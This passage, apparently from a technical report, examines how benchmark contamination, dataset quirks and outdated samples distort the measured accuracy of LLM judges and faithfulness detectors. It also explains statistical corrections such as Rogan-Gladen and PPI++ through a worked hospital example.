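Many of the datasets behind these benchmarks are public, labels included. A judge can therefore score well partly because it has met the material before, an advantage that it would lose on a hospital's private discharge letters. This can happen in three ways:

| What the judge is familiar with | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
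| Text or labels in its general training data | A model has read a news article, its summaries and the annotators' verdicts | Search the training data for the test items, or change details that shouldn't affect the verdict and see if the score falls |
| Labelled data from the same source | A detector trains on one of AggreFact's source datasets | Compare its training datasets with the benchmark's sources, and test it on a source it hasn't trained on |
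| Regularities peculiar to one source | A detector learns that RAGTruth's business descriptions are usually unfaithful | Compare it with a simple rule that ignores the answer, and report each task separately |

### General training data

Language models train on text from the web, which probably includes many of the news articles behind SummaC and AggreFact. Training on the annotators' labels could teach a model which summaries contain errors, while training on the articles alone does not. This risk is one reason Bean and colleagues prefer new data to reused data. New benchmarks soon face the same risk. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy them into code repositories, forums and other datasets.

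Some developers check their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, lists 30 benchmarks that the developers checked this way. A language model decided whether each suspicious training text would give an unfair advantage on a test question. None of the 30 benchmarks tests how well a model judges faithfulness.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they need indirect methods to detect contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which found that no detection method works consistently across types of contamination and levels of access to models. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Some commercial models supplied the missing option, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their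 training data.

That method doesn't suit a yes-or-no label, which a model can guess correctly half the time. A tester could instead remove the context and ask the judge for its verdicts. Balanced accuracy well above 50% would have to come from memory, general knowledge or clues in the answers' wording. That result wouldn't separate these causes, but it would show that a judge can get part of its score without checking the context.

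### Training on a benchmark's sources

In AggreFact, Tang and colleagues tested a detector called DAE that had been trained on XSumFaith, one of the benchmark's source datasets. They therefore left out DAE's results on XSum summaries by the two older groups of generators, which XSumFaith covers.

Tang and colleagues kept one method's result on the newest XSum summaries, where it scored highest, with a balanced accuracy of 73.1%. On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries it scored only 59.4%. Familiarity with XSum articles or with the annotators' standards may have helped it. But when Tang and colleagues used a single cutoff instead of one per dataset, the gap shrank from about 14 points to five, so the gap is weak evidence that familiarity helped.

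Developers train detectors on RAGTruth's public training split. LLM-AggreFact and ContextualJudgeBench both draw on RAGTruth, so such a detector has an advantage on them even if it has never seen the test answers, because it has already learned from the same tasks, generators and annotation rules.

### Quirks that detectors learn

Dubanowska and colleagues examined this advantage in detectors that use a generator's internal signals. ReDeEP, for example, combines how much attention the generator pays to the context with how much its stored knowledge changes its output. The rule described earlier, which looks only at the task, did almost as well on RAGTruth. When the researchers separated the three tasks, ReDeEP's AUC was much lower for all three generators:

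| Generator | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The pooled figure can exceed the other three because AUC is the chance that a random unfaithful answer gets a higher score than a random faithful one. In the pooled data, many of these comparisons are between a business description and an answer from another task. A detector that gives business descriptions higher scores gets most of them right, even if it can't distinguish faithful descriptions from unfaithful ones.

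The prompts for business descriptions contain structured data in a distinctive format. A simple classifier could recognize that format perfectly from Llama 2 7B's internal activity, so detectors that read this activity could use the format as a clue. This doesn't show that ReDeEP relies on it.

The researchers also trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of reading comprehension questions. All five had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The simplest, a logistic regression on the model's internal activity, fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.62 on Dolly when the researchers tuned its settings on that dataset, but 0.50 with the settings from RAGTruth.

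Part of the drop on SQuAD could come from differences in the texts and labels, so the results for separate tasks are clearer evidence of a quirk. The study also covers only detectors fitted to internal signals. A general model prompted with the context and answer hasn't been fitted to RAGTruth in this way, so the study doesn't show that such a judge would fail on other data.

### The shelf life of a trained judge

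Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much judges depend on the questions and generators in their training data. For difficult mathematics problems from DeepScaleR and exam questions from MMLU-Pro, they paired one right and one wrong answer from the same generator. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones, then tested the judges on new answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

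These are the consistent accuracies of the largest judge, Mistral-24B, on mathematics. It was trained both to imitate correct verdicts by GPT-4o and to prefer them to incorrect ones.

| Judge | Older models, seen questions | Older models, unseen questions | Newer models, seen questions | Newer models, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without judge training | 41.0% | 40.8% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
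| Trained on older models' answers | 76.9% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 75.7% | 68.5% | 81.3% | 71.1% |

When judging newer models' answers, the judge trained on such answers scored 10.2 points lower on questions it hadn't seen in training than on questions it had. The untrained judge scored about the same on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't harder. Training raised accuracy by 43.6 points on seen questions and 33.1 on unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent gain depended on having seen the questions. The rest was skill that carried over to similar questions. On MMLU-Pro, the largest drop from seen to unseen questions was 4.5 points.

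Singh and colleagues also conclude that judges trained on older answers struggle with newer ones. On unseen mathematics questions, these judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on newer models' answers, an average drop of 3.6 points. But the accuracy of the three untrained judges also fell, by an average of 3.5 points, so most of the drop is probably because the newer answers are harder to judge.

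Retraining gives better evidence that familiarity with the generators matters. When tested on newer answers, judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than judges trained on older answers. On older answers, their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Developers may therefore need to retrain their judges when the generators change.

Neither dataset tests faithfulness, where the correct verdict depends on a supplied text. Familiarity with the source data could still help a judge on faithfulness tests. In the FaithJudge experiment described earlier, o3-mini became much more accurate when it saw labelled summaries of the same passage. A judge trained on such summaries might have a similar advantage, and its score would then overstate its accuracy on new passages.

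### A documented overlap in reward models

The best-documented case of contamination involves reward models, which guide the training of other models. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets and used them to train reward models that ranked first and seventh on RewardBench.

In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert then reported that the training data shared prompts with the benchmark. He searched for shared sequences of at least seven words and found 673 matches in total, about 530 of them in mathematics and programming. If each match is a different item, the matches cover more than a fifth of RewardBench. Some could be coincidences, since programming tasks often use the same phrases.

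The overlap seems to have been accidental. Much of the training data came from a method that gives a model an empty chat template and has it generate a user's request. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained its Llama model on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model then reproduced them. A team can therefore contaminate its training data without copying anything from a benchmark.

Lambert released a cleaned dataset, and RewardBench's leaderboard now flags models trained on the original. But the Skywork team reports that its models scored higher in most categories after decontamination, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated their scores.

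A later case is more suspicious but less certain. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) tested a Skywork model whose developers had not released its 40 million training pairs. The test used 154 JudgeBench items whose prompts ask for the final answer letter to be repeated five times. Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which answer is right. The model's accuracy fell 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points.

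The extra loss is about a dozen items. It suggests that the model had adapted to JudgeBench's format, but it can't show whether the model had seen the test pairs, and Wang doesn't claim that it had.

Even when the training data doesn't overlap with a benchmark, developers can fit a model to it by repeatedly keeping changes that raise the score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the technical report for the model that Wang tested, notes that raising RewardBench scores from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently improve scores on other benchmarks. It also found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. A high rank on RewardBench may therefore reflect a base model and training data that suit that benchmark.

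### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025) is the main attempt to avoid reused prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests that people made to a chatbot. The researchers compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations to make sure none overlapped. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

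Those 20 points don't measure how much familiarity had raised the earlier scores, because the task also changed. RewardBench asks a model to choose between two answers, while most of RewardBench 2 asks it to find the one right answer among four. Chance falls from 50% to 25%. Suppose a model prefers a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones with probability

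$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

The score would drop 17 points without any change in skill or familiarity. The real drop is probably smaller, because the comparisons share the same right answer. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the model would be right about 78% of the time.

RewardBench 2 also changed the topics, adding factual accuracy, questions with several correct answers, and precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". The final score is a simple average over six areas, so one difficult area can lower it considerably.

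Malik and colleagues hadn't tuned their own reward models to do well on RewardBench, but 16 of 17 still scored 15 to 27 points lower on the new version. A drop in score is therefore weak evidence that a model was familiar with the first version. Stronger evidence is that scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for their own. Malik and colleagues see this as a possible sign that developers had fitted their models to the first version, though other developers' models may also vary in more ways.

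To test whether its scores predict useful performance, RewardBench 2 had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. This result is more convincing because the benchmark's prompts are new, so prompts shared with the other tests can't explain it.

The benchmark was a poorer guide to choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. Nine reward models with scores from about 50 to 69 produced similar results, raising a language model's average on other tests from 54.1 to about 60. Two that scored higher, at about 72 and 73, raised it to only 55.8 and 54.5. Both were built on a different version of Llama from the model being trained. So even a score on fresh prompts may not show how well a reward model will work in a particular training setup.

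### How strong is the evidence for faithfulness and completeness?

RewardBench 2 can't show whether judges of faithfulness or completeness score high because of skill or familiarity with the source data. Its factual accuracy items have no context to check an answer against, and their labels come from agreement between two language models.

For faithfulness, the strongest evidence concerns detectors trained on labelled data. It includes the results on RAGTruth and the small trained model that ranked much lower after Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels. Both cases suggest that the detectors learned patterns specific to a dataset rather than memorizing particular items.

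The evidence is weaker for general models that judge from a prompt. They could have trained on the public source datasets, but that doesn't show that their scores benefited. o1 can't have trained on ContextualJudgeBench's finished pairs, because Xu and colleagues tested o1 before publishing the pairs. It could have trained on some of the source texts and ratings, but it still failed on almost half of the pairs. Later models could have trained on the pairs and their labels, so higher scores would be harder to interpret.

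There is even less evidence for completeness. The version of Ministral-8B trained on 1,600 ContextualJudgeBench pairs did no better than guessing on the completeness pairs in its test. Familiarity with the benchmark didn't inflate that result, though a larger model might have learned more from the same pairs.

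## How can builders and users check whether a result holds for their own data?

Benchmark builders can check a good deal without collecting new labels. The easiest step is to report each judge's results by source dataset, generator and topic, with the number of items and a margin of error for each. This takes little extra work because the verdicts already exist. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

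The next measure is to leave out one source at a time and see whether the order of the judges changes. The balanced accuracies that Tamber and colleagues measured on four datasets make a small example:

| Average over | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | 77.4% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| Without AggreFact's newest group | 76.4% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Without RAGTruth's summaries | 74.8% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
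| Without TofuEval | 76.0% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Without FaithBench | 82.4% | 80.5% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o's lead over o3-mini depends on TofuEval, so a builder shouldn't claim that GPT-4o is the better judge in general. It is safer to conclude that Llama is the weakest of the judges, since it comes last in every row. But a stable order shows only that the result doesn't depend on any single source. The order could still be different for types of cases that are missing from every source.

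A builder who tests a trained detector on a left-out part of the data also has to retrain it without that part. *LEMON*, which proposes a detector that uses a generator's attention patterns, did this with six generators on an extended version of RAGTruth. On the generator left out of training, the new detector reached an AUC of 0.69, while two existing kinds of detector averaged 0.48 and 0.51, about the same as guessing.

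Builders can also list the case types that are missing, such as "no German, no laboratory tables, no generators newer than 2024". This takes minutes and would let the hospital estimate what share of its own cases the benchmark leaves out, and therefore how wide the range of possible accuracies is.

### New answers to old contexts

A more expensive option is to keep the old questions and contexts, have current models answer them, and label the new answers. *Judge's Verdict* did this with questions from six collections and answers from four open models. Three trained annotators scored each of the 1,994 answers after a pilot of 350 tasks in which they had to reach 80% accuracy. Their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79). However, they compared each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than checking it against a long document.

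In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) built eight test sets with a total of 534 items, partly from public benchmarks with new answers. Only one person labelled each item, so the labels can't be used to measure how often a second person would disagree.

*LEMON* extended RAGTruth using labels from Qwen2.5-32B, which tended to mark too much text as unsupported. When the researchers checked 90 new answers, 30 for each task, they found, for example, that the model had rejected the statement that a restaurant was in Santa Barbara, although the record listed the city.

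The check also shows that the standard had changed considerably. Qwen2.5-32B marked at least one error in 28 of the 30 answers to questions and in all 30 business descriptions. In the original RAGTruth, people found errors in 29.1% of the answers to questions and 68.6% of the descriptions. Some of the gap comes from errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, but newer generators are unlikely to be three times as unfaithful when answering questions.

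The researchers consider the labels accurate enough for training a detector. In a judge benchmark, they would cause three problems:

- A judge's score would partly measure its agreement with Qwen2.5-32B, so a better judge could lose credit for being right.
- The labelling model might overlook mistakes typical of its own family, which includes two of the three new generators. The researchers found few missed errors, but their sample was small.
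- A length limit cut off most of the new answers to questions but none of the old ones. Since nearly all the new answers in the sample have marked errors, a detector could learn to call any unfinished answer unfaithful.

A builder who can't afford to have people label everything could also run the labelling model on some of the old answers and compare its labels with the human ones. This would show how much stricter the model is. People should also label a random sample of the new answers.

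### Audit old data or collect new data?

Bean and colleagues give builders who reuse data a checklist of four points:

1. Document whether the benchmark adapts an earlier dataset or benchmark.
2. Analyse and report the strengths and limitations of the earlier work.
3. Report performance on the new benchmark and compare it with performance on the original.
4. Explain any changes to the data and how they make the benchmark a more valid measure.

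The third point is the hardest to follow when a benchmark changes the format of the original data. ContextualJudgeBench turns ratings of single answers into pairs, so its scores have a different chance level from scores on the original answers. A builder could still compare how the judges rank on the two sets.

Bean and colleagues prefer new datasets, but auditing old data takes less work. When Seo and colleagues checked LLM-AggreFact and related datasets, two reviewers each read 344 of 1,749 items, or 688 readings before they rechecked disagreements. Having three annotators label each of 1,749 new items would take 5,247 readings, more than seven times as many.

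With a budget of 2,000 readings, a builder could do an audit of that size and still label more than 400 new items three times each. That is probably a better use of the money than labeling about 670 new items and reusing no old ones, as long as the new items cover case types missing from the old data. It is not better if the old data has little in common with the cases of interest or if judges have probably trained on its labels, because an audit can't fix either problem.

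### Labelling a local sample

A user can check a judge most directly by labelling some of their own cases. The hospital should draw a random sample of summaries its current summarizer wrote in recent weeks, because summaries that doctors complained about would give a distorted picture. Annotators should decide on their labels before they see the judge's verdicts. When labelling completeness, they should list the necessary facts before they read the summary.

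If the judge is right on about 85% of summaries, the number needed for a margin of error of five points is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

A random sample of about 200 summaries is enough to estimate a judge's overall accuracy, but not to estimate how many errors it misses. If 10% of summaries are unfaithful, the sample contains only about 20 unfaithful ones. A judge that caught 16 of them would have a detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 2,460 random summaries.

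A stratified sample can reduce the labelling work. The hospital divides its summaries into groups, labels more from the groups where errors are likely, such as summaries of long letters, and then weights each group by its share of all the summaries. Labelling more of the summaries that the judge flagged would turn up more errors, but not the ones it missed. Summaries that only a second judge flagged are a good place to look for those missed errors.

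For very rare errors, such as wrong doses, planted examples are more practical than random sampling, because finding no errors in a random sample of 196 shows only that the rate is probably below about 1.5%.

One annotator per summary is usually too few. Suppose each annotator gives a wrong label 10% of the time, independently of the others. A judge with a true accuracy of 85% would score 78% against one annotator's labels and 83% against the majority label of three. The hospital can get the same majority labels by having two people label every summary and a third label only the 18% on which they disagree. For 196 summaries, that takes about 427 readings (36 hours at five minutes each) instead of 588.

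Annotators can settle some disagreements by pointing to a sentence in the letter. The hospital should report the rest separately. Suppose 18 of the 196 summaries remain disputed, and the judge is right on 155 of the other 178. Its accuracy is 87% on the settled cases and between 79% and 88% overall, depending on how many of the disputed cases are counted as correct. If most disputes concern the same question, such as whether a summary may explain what a drug is for, the hospital should choose a rule and relabel those cases.

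### Why borrowed error rates mislead

Once the hospital has a judge, it may want to know what share of all its summaries are unfaithful. The share that the judge flags is a biased estimate of this. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge flags a share $r$ of the summaries, the corrected rate is

$$\hat e = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

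Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of faithful ones that it accepts.

Suppose the judge flags 20% of the summaries, and the local sample gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. A benchmark of clear-cut cases could easily give a specificity of 0.97 instead. If the hospital used that figure, the result would be 0.17 / 0.77, or 22.1%, which is worse than no correction because the uncorrected 20% is closer to 14.3%.

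Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure with real judges. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judges marked the answers right or wrong. The answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. These are the differences that each method estimated, in percentage points:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
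|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large's balanced accuracy was about 69% on Qwen's answers and 55% on Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. With shared rates, the correction gave the wrong direction with high confidence. Using separate rates made the intervals too wide to be useful (about −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large). Only PPI++, a method explained below, got the direction right, but it exaggerated the difference.

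Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before sharing the estimates across models. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics, the judges' error rates on the two models weren't clearly different, and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

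### Combining many verdicts with few labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, also corrects a judge with human labels, but it uses them differently. Suppose the hospital runs its judge on 10,000 summaries:

1. The judge flags 2,000 of them, or 20%.
2. Annotators label a random sample of 200 and find 30 unfaithful summaries, or 15%.
3. The judge flagged 24 of those 30 and 17 of the other 170, a total of 41, or 20.5% of the sample.
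4. In the sample, the judge's rate is therefore 5.5 points too high.
5. Subtracting 5.5 points from the 20% for all summaries gives 14.5%.

PPI++ is a refinement that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's rate on all summaries and its rate on the sample:

$$\hat e = 15\% + \lambda\,(20\% - 20.5\%)$$

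The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here $\lambda$ is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 14.7%. If the verdicts had no relation to the human labels, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the human rate.

The sample also gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so the methods can be compared on the same data:

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
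|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20.0% | 0.8 points, but biased |
| 200 human labels alone | 15.0% | 4.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 14.3% | 6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.5% | 4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 14.7% | 3.9 points |

Using the judge alone gives the smallest margin of error but the worst estimate. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and then divides by 0.70, which magnifies the uncertainty. PPI++ does best, with about the precision of 320 human labels. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts.

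Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived a condition for when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time even when half of the answers are wrong, and about 93% of the time when only 10% are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between two answers, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

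Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correction removes bias. They estimated how often each of six models won on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish similar models.

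In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. If the same judge had accepted half of the answers instead of 30%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

### Using labels from older generators

Developers often have human labels for older models but not for the one they want to assess. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels can be used to correct judges' errors. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same 14 models judge all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so they overstated how well the models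 wrote feedback.

The worst single judge misestimated a generator's share of valid feedback by 17.6 percentage points. The largest error fell to 2.8 points when feedback was rejected if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. Jain and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from labelled generators and applies those estimates to a new generator. The model's error was 15.8 points with no labelled generators and 1.2 points with five.

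The improvement from 2.8 to 1.2 points is less certain than it looks. Calibrating on five generators leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. Five of the six generators were also similar, with 92.8% to 95.4% valid feedback. Estimating each generator's rate as the average of the other five, without any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same across generators, which was false for biology in Fiedler's study.

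### When the sample goes out of date

A local sample becomes outdated as the summaries change, and the error this causes depends on the correction method. Suppose the hospital improves its summarizer, and the share of unfaithful summaries falls from 15% to 7.5%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it now flags 15.25% of summaries. With the old sample, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 7.5%, prediction-powered inference gives 9.8%, and PPI++ gives 12.2%. PPI++ was the most precise method on a fresh sample, but it has the largest error here because it relies more on the rate humans found in the old sample. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in prediction-powered inference when they simulated samples with the wrong mix of right and wrong answers.

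The Rogan-Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new summarizer rewords the letters more, so the judge accepts only 85% of the faithful summaries instead of 90%. If 15% of the summaries are unfaithful, the judge flags 24.75% of all summaries, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 21.1%.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a direct test. The user labels some of the new system's answers and checks whether the corrected scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the user should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores. The test needs enough labels to detect a change. In the hospital's example, 50 new labels would give a margin of error of about nine points on the average difference between the judge and the annotators, so a smaller change could go unnoticed.

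The judge can change too, such as when its developer updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with permanent human labels and running the judge on it regularly. Because the items never change, a lasting change in the results must come from the judge. The fixed set can't show whether the judge still works on new kinds of summaries, so the hospital also needs a fresh random sample whenever it changes the summarizer, and occasionally even if it doesn't.
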